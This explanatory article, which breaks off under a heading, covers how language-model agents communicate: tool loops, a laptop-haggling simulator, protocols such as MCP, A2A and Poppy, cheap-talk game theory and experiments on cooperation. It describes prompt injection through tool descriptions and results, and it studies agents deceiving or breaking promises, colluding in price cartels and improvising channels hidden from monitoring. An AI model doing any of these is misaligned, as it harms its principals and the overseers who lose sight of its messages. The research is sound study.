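# Communication between language-model agents: negotiation, games and collaboration

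## What are language-model agents, and what happens when one writes to another?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to pursue a goal by acting through other software. People use agents to search the web, write code and make purchases. When several agents share a task, or work for different people who have business with each other, they usually communicate by writing messages in ordinary language. Researchers study what this communication makes possible, such as teamwork and bargaining on people's behalf. They also study its dangers, since a message can mislead the agent that reads it, and two agents can reach an understanding that harms somebody outside the conversation.

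The model at the centre of an agent takes a stretch of text, computes which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The text it works from at each step is its context, which *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes as "the set of tokens included when sampling" from the model. A context normally opens with a system prompt, in which the developer sets out the model's role, aims and constraints. The rest consists of the user's requests, documents, search results and the model's own earlier output.

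A model can produce only text, so it acts through tool calls. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as a web search or a payment service, with a description of each. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, ordinary software carries out the operation and adds the result to the context as text. The model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The software then runs the model again on the longer context, and this cycle, called the agent loop, continues until the model writes a final answer or the software stops it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it because in some systems another model does.

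### One exchange, step by step

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, built a simulator in which two agents haggle over an item. In one worked example, the item is a used laptop. The buyer's agent may pay at most $1,200, the seller's agent may accept no less than $900, and neither is told the other's limit. The agents in the simulator can look up only past prices, but suppose that the seller here is a shop whose agent can look up stock.

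1. The seller's agent asks $1,400. The software that runs the exchange turns this offer into a line of plain text and adds it to the context of the buyer's agent.
2. That context now holds the buyer's system prompt, with its role, its $1,200 limit, a formula for its gain, a list of tools and some advice on haggling, and after all this the new line. The buyer's model first writes some reasoning, which the other side never receives. Then it writes two tool calls. One sends a message that the price is too high for a used laptop, and the other makes a formal offer of $950.
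3. The software executes both calls and adds the message and the offer, as text, to the context of the seller's agent.
4. The software runs the seller's model, whose output is a request to search the stock database. The software runs the search, adds the answer (say, that three similar laptops have sat unsold for months) and runs the model again.
5. The seller's model now writes a reply: it cannot go that low, but it can give a discount. With the reply comes a formal offer of $1,150. The buyer's agent offers $1,050, the seller's agent calls the tool that accepts, and the sale closes.

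The seller's model received both the shop's instructions and the buyer's complaint about the price as tokens in a single sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. Developers do mark which parts of a context come from the system prompt, the user or a tool, using special tokens that differ between model families. These marks have some effect. When the experiments in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) changed only the role label around a byte-identical passage, the label influenced whether models openly flagged an error. But the label is also text, which the model has learned to weigh, and it does not separate instructions from data the way a well-built database does. An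 outsider can exploit this by planting text that an agent follows as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

The trace doesn't show that the model keeps nothing between steps. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* describes the interface as "stateless", which means that the developer's software must send the entire history with every request. That history can even include turns that the developer wrote and labelled as the model's own. When the next customer arrives, the shop's agent has no record of the laptop sale unless some software stored one and supplies it again. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a model that Google has a new chief executive. The model can use this for the rest of the conversation, but not when it talks to the next user.

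Developers work around this by having the agent write notes to a file through a tool and read them back later. Agents also need such notes within a single long job, because their contexts fill up. In the negotiation simulator of Bergemann and colleagues, the context starts at about 2,500 tokens and grows by about 1,100 each round, so a 16,000-token window is full after 12 or 13 rounds. Larger windows postpone the problem, but Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the context grows. A common remedy is to have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, but the summary can omit a detail that later matters. If an agent promises something to another agent and the text recording the promise is lost, the agent will usually have no memory of it.

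The remark that the price was too high affected the sale only by being part of the context from which the seller's model produced a lower offer and, a round later, an acceptance. That acceptance committed the seller's principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for). The effects a message can have depend on the tools of the agent that reads it. An agent that can only write replies can be persuaded to write a foolish one, but an agent with access to a bank account can also be persuaded to make a payment.

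### Older negotiating programs

Programs negotiated with one another long before language models existed. In classic multi-agent systems they used formal languages, the first of which was KQML, according to *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025). Every message in such a language carried a label, called the performative, that identified its purpose. Bădică and colleagues give the example of a buyer's program that needs the price of an item from a shop's program. In FIPA-ACL, a more formal successor to KQML, the buyer's program sends a structured object whose performative is "request". A language-model agent can instead write "Find out how much item 66A costs!", and the receiver has to infer from the wording that this is a request.

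Bargaining programs worked in a similar way. The designer gave each program a utility function, a formula that scores every possible deal for its owner, and a fixed protocol determined who could make what kinds of offers and when. Some of these programs were very good. Bergemann and colleagues cite agents that Green and Plunkett trained in 2022 on records of eBay haggling. Without any conversation, these agents outperformed human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer.

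Conventional programs could not discuss anything the protocol left out. Both sides had to share a vocabulary in advance, and they tended to fail in new situations. A language-model agent can offer to throw in a charger, ask why the price is so high or appeal to fairness. But it is less predictable, because the same prompt can produce different replies and its price limit is a sentence in a prompt instead of a line of code. The system prompt in the laptop simulator instructs the model to check its gain before it decides. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in the seller's role, accepted a price below its own limit in 2.3% of the negotiations where no price could have suited both sides (OpenAI's o3 never did). A conventional program with the check written into its code would not have made that mistake.

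This is a fair argument for mixing the two approaches, as the simulator does. Its agents talk freely but make and accept offers through structured tool calls. Bergemann and colleagues chose this design because in free dialogue it is often unclear whether a price is a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Newer standards also put some fixed structure around natural language, including MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other.

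Bădică and colleagues also report a criticism from the older field that developers often train models to answer a user rather than deal with other agents, which leaves the models weak at working out what another agent believes or wants. Models have changed a good deal since 2025, so this claim is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

### Terms from game theory

Game theory studies situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do as well as on its own choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A player's reservation value is the worst deal it should accept. For the laptop, this is *b* = $1,200 for the buyer and *s* = $900 for the seller. At a price *p*, the buyer's payoff is *b* − *p* and the seller's is *p* − *s*. If there is no deal, both get zero.

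The two payoffs add up to *b* − *s*, here $300, whatever the price. This total gain from a deal is called the surplus. At $1,050 each side gets $150. At $1,150 the seller would have got $250, or 83% of the surplus. If the buyer's limit is below the seller's, there is no surplus, and the right result is no deal. Bergemann and colleagues also give an example of this, in which the buyer's limit is $850 and the seller's is $1,100. Each agent states its limit, the buyer's agent quits, and both get a payoff of zero, which is the best they could have done.

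Bargaining is a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The buyer and seller both prefer any price between $900 and $1,200 to no sale, but within that range each dollar one side gains comes from the other.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. Suppose a buyer and seller know each other's limits and each secretly write down one price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If both write $1,000, a buyer who wrote less instead would lose the deal, and one who wrote more would pay more. The reverse holds for the seller, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true of every other price from $900 to $1,200, and the theory doesn't predict which one they will reach. Talking beforehand could settle the price, and once they have agreed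 on $1,000, neither has a reason to write a different one.

Messages of this sort are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't itself change anyone's payoff and they bind nobody. The laptop simulator's messaging tool is a pure example because it has "no direct effect on negotiation state". A formal offer is different because the other side can accept it and close the deal at that price.

In other games, cheap talk should in theory have no effect. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each decide whether to share some data. If both share, each gets 3. If both withhold, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each agent gets more by withholding, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to withhold. A promise to share doesn't change these payoffs, so players who care only about their payoffs should break it. Language models may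 not behave like such players. Bădică and colleagues observe that a model draws on its training on human text rather than calculating an equilibrium, and people in that text quite often keep their word.

Agents' claims about their limits are harder to trust when those limits are secret. The buyer's agent would gain if the seller's agent believed that the buyer's limit was $1,000, so the seller's agent has good reason to discount what it hears about that limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when limits are private, no trading procedure that is voluntary, needs no outside subsidy and gives nobody a reason to lie can, in general, guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through. A few missed deals therefore do not prove that agents negotiate badly.

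### What "unrestricted" means

The laptop agents' conversations are limited to two parties, ten rounds and three tool calls a turn. Unrestricted communication has no such limits. A designer can also loosen one limit and keep the others. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes a survey by Chen and colleagues that sorts communication between agents by who, whom, when, what and why. A slightly different division is more useful for weighing benefits against risks.

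| Part | In the laptop simulator | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write to whom | One buyer's agent and one seller's agent, in turn | Any agent to any other, including agents of strangers |
| In what form | Plain language, and offers in a fixed format | Any form, including private codes |
| Whether the text lasts | Until the negotiation ends | Indefinitely, in files that later runs read |
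| Whether people can read it | Yes, the simulator records every message and offer | Perhaps nobody can |
| What it can set in motion | The sale of one item | Anything the receiving agent's tools can do |

*Beyond tokens* surveys latent communication, in which models exchange internal numerical states instead of words. Such methods can save time, but a person who looks at the messages sees only numbers.

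The last row of the table probably matters most for harm. A thousand agents that can only chat can affect the world less than two agents that can move money. The first row is the hardest to enforce, because a channel is anything that carries text from one agent to another, even if nobody built it for that purpose. Two agents with no messaging tool still have a channel if one can write to a folder that the other reads.

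## Through what channels do agents reach each other and their tools?

The laptop negotiation used a single link between two agents. With more agents, a developer has to decide which of them can write to which, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 agents and 4,950 for 100.

### Four arrangements

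In a direct conversation, agents send messages to one another. If the messages are private, only the sender and the receiver have the text in their contexts. In a group chat, every agent receives every message, so each agent has more to read as the group grows. If each of 100 agents writes 200 tokens a round, each must read 19,800 tokens from the others every round, which is more than the 16,000-token window in the negotiation simulator of Bergemann and colleagues. Sarkar and Sarkar (2025), in *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP*, report a related problem with AutoGen, a toolkit that often broadcasts messages to a group. As the system becomes more complex, developers find it harder to manage the agents' contexts and keep the agents aligned with each other.

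A developer can cut the number of links by making one agent the orchestrator, which splits up the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Ten agents then need 9 links and a hundred need 99. The orchestrator sees every report, while a subordinate sees only its own assignment and any background sent with it. This keeps contexts short, but if the orchestrator leaves out a detail, the subordinate has no other agent to ask. The orchestrator can also become a bottleneck, as Sarkar and Sarkar find in MetaGPT, a framework that organises agents for jobs such as software development. According to Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026), OpenAI lets developers build an agent that distributes work to specialists or one that transfers a request to another agent altogether. The developer can fix the route in advance or let the model choose.

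Agents can also leave text in a shared folder or on a board, where others read it when they need it. Each agent needs only one link, to the folder or board, to reach all the others. The writer doesn't have to know who the readers are, and an agent that starts work next week can read a note from today. Whether it can tell who wrote the note depends on what the software records. In a variant called publish–subscribe, agents register for topics and the software forwards new items on each topic to them.

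Real systems mix these designs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an experimental feature that lets agents on a team message each other directly and share a task list. The feature is off by default, according to Exame.

All of these usually have one owner. But on an open network, agents belonging to different people and companies contact one another, and they join and leave over time. Nobody has a complete list of members or sees all the traffic, and an agent knows about a stranger only what the stranger publishes or writes. Such agents need a protocol, a shared set of rules for finding and addressing each other.

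### The Model Context Protocol: from an agent to a tool

Developers used to write a separate connection for every combination of AI application and tool, so 10 applications and 20 tools could require 200 connections. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, for a total of 30. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to provide such a standard. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools. The application that runs the model is the host, and it contains a client that handles the connection to the server. Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores* cites industry estimates of more than 10,000 public MCP servers.

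Take the shop's agent from the laptop sale, which searches a stock database. Over MCP, the search would work as follows.

1. **Discovery.** The shop's developer enters the server's address in the host application or picks the server from a directory. ChatGPT and Claude both have such directories.
2. **Authentication.** A remote server can require a sign-in through OAuth, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. The client receives an access token, a string that it attaches to later requests. MCP also permits servers that require no sign-in.
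3. **Description.** The client asks which tools the server has. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a formal list of the inputs it takes. The host then puts the descriptions in the model's context, a practice that IETF's *AI Protocols* (2025), a draft at the internet's main standards body, describes as part of how developers build agents.
4. **Request.** The model writes a tool call with the search terms, and the client sends it to the server as a structured message.
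5. **Result.** The server runs the search and returns the answer, usually as text, which the host adds to the context.

MCP fixes the format of these messages but cannot check whether they are true. A server's owner could describe a tool as a stock search when it also copies every query to a competitor, and the shop would see no difference in the exchange. Descriptions and results both enter the context as text, so a dishonest owner can use either for prompt injection. Directories help if whoever runs them vets the entries, though a tool from a verified publisher can still return a false answer. In June 2026 a coalition that included Google, Microsoft and GitHub published Agentic Resource Discovery, a draft standard for how agents find and verify tools online (Southern, 2026, *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*).

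### Agent2Agent: from one agent to another

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. According to *Ungovernable By Definition*, an article in the AI Central newsletter, A2A had reached version 1.0 by April 2026, with more than 150 organisations supporting it.

Suppose the shop's agent has sold the laptop and needs a courier company's agent to arrange delivery. The courier publishes an agent card, a file at a standard location on its website. The card describes the agent's skills in ordinary language and lists the formats it accepts, the address for messages and the kind of authentication required. The shop obtains credentials separately, because A2A doesn't issue them, and its agent attaches them to each request.

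The shop's agent then sends a message, which can contain text, files and structured data. The courier's agent can reply at once or open a task, which has an identifier and a status. If it needs to know the parcel's weight, it sets the status to "input required" and asks. Once it has the answer, it finishes the job, marks the task as completed and attaches the result, such as a delivery confirmation. For a job that takes hours, it can send updates along the way.

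An MCP tool normally takes inputs and returns a result, whereas an agent reached through A2A can ask questions and work on a task for days. The boundary isn't strict, because a developer can put an agent behind an MCP server, where it appears to the calling model as another tool.

A2A doesn't show the shop's agent which model the courier's agent uses or what instructions it follows. The courier can sign its card cryptographically. A valid signature proves who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but the courier may still have exaggerated the skills it lists. A2A also doesn't settle whether a quoted price binds the courier, or who pays if the laptop never arrives. AI Central points out that neither MCP nor A2A came with a certification programme or any governance duties for adopters. This made the protocols easy to adopt and left their creators with no say over how others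 use them.

Authentication can be weak even among agents with a single owner. *AAuth in a Working Agent Fleet* (2026), an operator's survey of a small fleet of agents in daily use, found a mixture of cryptographic keys, one shared access token and names that agents asserted without proof. A shared token shows that a message came from somewhere in the fleet, but any agent that holds it can claim to be another. The operator acknowledges that the survey covers only one deployment.

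### Buying things

According to *how does agentic commerce work*, by the industry's Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), when an agent buys something for a user, the merchant needs to know which agent is asking and the payment provider needs proof that the user authorised the purchase. The agent needs a way to pay without seeing the card number, and everyone needs a record in case something goes wrong.

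Companies published standards for each of these needs in 2025 and 2026. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol covers the whole purchase, from finding a product to support after the sale. TSG's *Google Takes Agentic Retail into Chat* reports that Google developed it with retailers including Target and Walmart. Under the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa developed with the internet company Cloudflare, an approved agent signs its requests so that a merchant can tell it from a malicious bot. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol carries orders from ChatGPT to the merchant. Stripe explains that the merchant can still decline them. A payment token hides the shopper's card details from the merchant.

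Three more standards handle payment, identity and approval, and Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) describes how they fit together. With x402, an agent pays for each request in stablecoins (digital tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency). With x401, it presents credentials that show whom it represents and what it may do. AP2, another Google standard, records the user's instructions and approvals. AAIF says no single protocol yet covers a full purchase across the entire web.

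### The Personal Agent Protocol

Many companies have had only two ways to deal with a customer's agent. They could block it, as Amazon did in September 2026 with Muse, Meta's personal agent, and as JPMorgan Chase did in October with several outside agents. Otherwise the agent signed in with the customer's password, and the company's logs showed an ordinary human visit. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), an article about a product that offers an alternative, calls this impersonation rather than delegation. Amazon's stated concern is that it can't tell whether a bot is acting on a real customer's wishes. Mint's *Amazon doesn’t want Meta’s AI agent to shop on its site* adds that agents don't look at ads and that Amazon would rather people used its own shopping bot.

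On 6 October 2026 Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", and they published draft 0.1 three days later. The protocol's site gives the example of a customer who wants to return a jacket. The customer's agent reads a file on the shop's website to learn how to reach the shop's own agent, then asks that agent about the return. When the shop needs to see the order, the customer signs in on the shop's own page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes or both. The shop then issues a short-lived token, and one session covers the conversation, the website and any direct requests to the shop's software. In a conversation, each side states whether a person or an AI is speaking.

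As of 11 October, the Poppy draft did not yet cover payments, notifications or finer permissions, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker. OpenAI and Visa had joined as design partners, but the announcements didn't name Anthropic, Google or Amazon. In a live demonstration described in PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*, Muse contacted the agent of the mortgage company Rocket and obtained a preapproval letter for a Rocket executive within moments. The demonstration is good evidence that the two agents can connect, but it doesn't show whether a borrower would get good terms.

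Neely (2026), a consultant, raises a similar objection in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*. Neely welcomes an open standard but notes that it can control who gets access and still leave open who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. The announcement also barely addresses what happens when an agent's interests conflict with its customer's. Sign-in and permissions don't solve this, since an agent can pass every check and still mislead the agent it is talking to.

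The number of standards is a problem because agents that follow different ones may be unable to deal with each other. On 22 November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* reported that rival AI companies were creating protocols for agents together. Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* describes one example, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba gave agent technologies to a neutral foundation. The companies' own assistants may take longer to connect. Exame reports that on 1 December Samir Ahmed, who leads technical work on OpenAI's personal assistants, called Dots, said the company wanted them to communicate with each other but was not actively working on it.

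### Text, structured data and internal states

A buyer's agent might write, "I can pay $1,050 if the battery is original and you deliver by Friday." Free text like this can express any condition, though the receiving model may misread it. A structured message puts the price and delivery date in separate fields, so ordinary software can compare the price with the buyer's limit and stop an offer that is too high, with very little computation. But if the format has no field for the battery, that condition is lost. Structured messages aren't always shorter, since field names and punctuation also use tokens. People can read both forms, and A2A and Poppy let agents combine them.

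Models can also exchange internal states. *Beyond tokens* surveys this method, called latent communication. Before a model picks each token, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the context so far, and most of this detail is lost when it picks one. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits (2¹⁷ = 131,072), while a single internal list of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, occupies 65,536 bits. Much of that may be redundant or useless to the receiver, but it can include information that a text message would need extra words to convey, such as how close the model came to a different answer.

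Latent communication, in which agents exchange internal states instead of text, can save time because the sender doesn't have to write its message token by token and the receiver may not have to process all the text again. But it requires transferring far more data. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, stores about 128 kilobytes of internal states for each token it has read, so 1,000 tokens take up roughly 130 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes for the text itself. This is manageable inside a data centre but awkward between companies. Internal states are also of little use to a different model unless someone trains a converter, and the public interfaces of commercial models generally don't expose them. Latent communication is therefore more practical for a company that runs many copies of one model than for a customer's agent and a shop's. The company would lose a readable record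 of what its agents tell each other, though, since researchers can only partly decode internal states.

### Shared tools as channels

Any tool that one agent can write to and another can read, such as a shared folder, is a channel between them. A calendar entry, a comment in a program or a note in a stock database can carry a message.

People already use shared files deliberately to pass messages between agents. According to *Agent-Channel Fan-Out* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, when two of a person's agent sessions have to coordinate, the person usually falls back on a file in a shared temporary directory and tells the second session to read it. The file has no addressee or reliable record of its author, and nothing filters what the second agent reads. Agents can also improvise channels without instructions, as some did in 2026 when they created their own message boards. Removing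 agents' messaging tools may therefore remove only the channel that was easiest to monitor.

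## Does talking make agents cooperate, and do they keep their word?

A protocol such as A2A can deliver one agent's promise to another, but it can't make the promise binding. Economists have studied for decades how non-binding promises affect people's behavior. In 2025 and 2026 researchers ran similar experiments on language models, mostly small games in which each agent reads what the others say they will do and then chooses what to do.

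### When cheap talk is believable

Cheap talk can be informative, even though nothing stops a speaker who would gain from a lie. The economists Farrell and Rabin argue in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that a misled listener makes mistakes, which often hurt the speaker too. In their main example, Sally applies to a company that has one demanding job and one easy job, and only she knows how able she is. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high and overwhelmed in the demanding job if it is low. Then she wants the company to know the truth, and it can believe what she tells it. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will claim high ability regardless, and the company learns nothing.

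Many situations fall between these two. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a speaker with a limited motive to exaggerate can still convey some information if the messages are vague. Suppose that Sally's ability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and that she would like the company to overestimate it by 0.1. She can't credibly state an exact number, because if the company subtracted 0.1 from every claim, she would add 0.2. But suppose the company only distinguishes between "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and assumes her ability is in the middle of the range she names, at 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is 0.25, she would like the company to believe 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "below 0.3". If it is 0.35, she would like the company to believe 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so she truthfully says "above 0.3".

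If *b* is the amount by which she wants to exaggerate, the dividing line in this example lies at ½ − 2*b*. The line reaches zero when *b* is ¼, and at that value or above, nothing she says is informative. By the same logic, a seller's agent that aims to make a buyer slightly overrate a laptop can credibly say whether the laptop's condition is good or poor, but can't credibly score it out of 100.

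In all these cases there is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says and the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. People also tell the truth more often than self-interest requires. In one bargaining experiment that Farrell and Rabin cite, participants who could talk achieved greater gains from trade than Myerson and Satterthwaite's theoretical limit for self-interested traders with private information.

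### Two games with promises

Sally's claims are about a fact, whereas a promise is about what the speaker will do. Whether a promise is worth keeping depends on the game. The table gives one player's payoff in two standard games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| What the two players do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
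|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (hunt stag) | 3 | 4 |
| You defect (hunt hare), the other cooperates | 5 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma here has the same payoffs as the earlier example of two agents deciding whether to share data. In a single round, an agent gets a higher payoff by breaking a promise to cooperate than by keeping it, whatever the other agent does.

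Repetition can change this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose both agents cooperate until one of them defects, after which they defect for ever. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

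3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

With δ at 0.8, for instance, keeping the promise is worth 15 and breaking it is worth 9. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so talk can help by getting both agents to expect cooperation. The same incentives can sustain a price cartel between sellers' agents, at their customers' expense. The argument for cooperating fails if the agents know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

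In the stag hunt, a promise to hunt stag is worth keeping even in a single round, provided the other player believes it. If the other player hunts stag, you get 4 by joining in and only 3 by catching a hare. But the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player who means to hunt hare also prefers the other to hunt stag, since that yields 3 instead of 2. Such a player would make the same promise, so the promise doesn't reveal what the player intends. This matters because a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If *p* is the probability that the other player hunts stag, you expect 4*p* from hunting stag and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from hunting hare, so you should hunt stag only if *p* is at least two-thirds.

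*Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* reports that Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would work anyway, and it tests their conjecture. Experiments with people by Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, partly supported both sides. Players settled on the worse equilibrium without messages, and messages moved them towards the better one. But agreements were fragile in games where, as here, each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice.

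### Messages and steadier play

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents play four games for ten rounds each, without telling them the number of rounds. Two were the prisoner's dilemma in the table and a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs. The others were Snowdrift, in which it is best to do the opposite of the other player, and Harmony, in which cooperating is always better. In half of the runs, each agent wrote one sentence to the other before every round, and the software revealed both sentences at once. The researchers used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and six settings such as business and international relations. They ran 19,200 ten-round games.

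Lorè and colleagues measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Agents switched 63.8% of the time on average without messages and 18.9% with them. Tossing a coin each round would produce a switch only half the time, so random choices can't explain the first figure. It comes mainly from two of the models, Qwen and Granite, which switched over 90% of the time. Most of their agents alternated between cooperating and defecting, often in step with each other, even in Harmony, where defecting makes no sense. The researchers mention that such models may tend not to repeat the action they wrote last, but they did not test this.

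Much of the reported improvement therefore comes from correcting an unusual fault in two small models. In the other two models, Gemma and Falcon, messages reduced switching by 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 became significantly steadier and 5 became less steady, all 5 in social or team settings.

Messages made the agents more cooperative as well as steadier. In the four games, the share of cooperative actions rose by 18 to 23 percentage points, and the average payoff rose by 0.4 to 1.0 per round. The differences between games fit the theory less well. A believed promise should help most in the stag hunt, but switching fell least in that game, and Falcon's agents switched about as often there with messages as without.

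To find out whether the content of the messages mattered, the researchers took recorded games and replaced only the latest message in an agent's context. They then computed how likely the model was to choose each action. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of text reduced expected switching compared with no message. A negative number means switching increased.

| Text in place of the latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
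|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Content mattered for Qwen. When both carried the partner's label, a real message did 21 points better than unrelated text. But unrelated text without the label still produced more than half the benefit of a real message. For Falcon, unrelated text worked as well as a real message. For Granite, the latest message had almost no immediate effect, even though messages cut switching by 73.5 points over whole games. Its agents may have been responding to the accumulated history, or to their own earlier messages.

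Agents also responded to a message differently depending on what the partner had just done. The researchers gave each model a standard message about either mutual benefit or putting oneself first. After the partner had cooperated, the selfish message raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points compared with the friendly one. After the partner had defected, it lowered switching by 24.3 points. A message that matched the partner's recent conduct seems to have made the next action more predictable. This is some evidence that the models weigh a partner's messages against its actions, but it comes from small models and can't show how larger ones behave.

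### Public messages in a conflict game

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used larger models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) in a game about war. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. For each agent, the outcomes from best to worst are attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while peaceful. Chupilkin gave the models this ranking, which is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, without numerical payoffs. Games could last up to ten periods, but in most versions the agents didn't know the limit.

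Each version ran 80 times, 20 times for each model.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| The same, with three agents and no messages | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods, no messages | 100% |

The last row matches what the theory predicts for a game with a known end. Three-quarters of the wars in that row began in the first period. Claude Sonnet never went to war in the first two versions, but did so in all 20 games of known length.

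There were 18 fewer wars with public messages than without them, and GPT-5 Mini accounted for half of the difference. In the public log, one GPT-5 agent proposed that whoever wanted to end the peace should announce it a round in advance, so that neither side need fear a surprise. The rule is not binding, so an agent planning a surprise attack would agree to it too. Other agents used the log to announce that they were attacking.

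Chupilkin suggests that messages reduced war by helping agents to signal their intentions and build trust, but the timing of the wars makes this hard to accept as the main cause. Each agent writes its message together with its action, and the other agent sees the message only in the following period, so no agent had read a message when it chose its first action. Yet 51 of the 52 wars in the version without messages began in the first period, as did 33 of the 34 wars in the version with them. The difference must therefore have come from the prospect of talking, or from the added instructions about a public log, which may by themselves suggest a friendlier sort of game. Only one game in each version turned to war after a peaceful first period, so there were few later wars for the messages to prevent.

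With the channel, wars in which both agents attacked at once fell from 27 to 7, but wars in which one agent attacked a peaceful opponent went from 25 to 27. The channel therefore did not protect peaceful agents from attack, and such attacks are the main worry for somebody who sends an agent to deal with strangers.

### How researchers measure a lie

A broken promise is easy to detect because the software records both the announcement and the action. But an agent that changes its mind after reading the others' announcements also breaks its promise, and few people would call that a lie. To distinguish lies from changes of mind, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had each agent write a private plan, then a public announcement, and then choose an action.

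In one of their games, five diners agree to split a bill equally. An expensive dish brings $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one brings $5 and costs $2. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. If one diner orders the expensive dish while the rest order the cheap one, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead and the others $1.80 each. This makes the game a five-player prisoner's dilemma. An agent that announces a cheap order can behave in four ways.

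| Private plan | Announcement | Order | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Honest |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Planned lie, carried out |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned lie, abandoned |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Promise broken on impulse |

Researchers can also read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for signs that the agent knows it is deceiving somebody. They usually have another model read and score it.

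### How often agents break a promise

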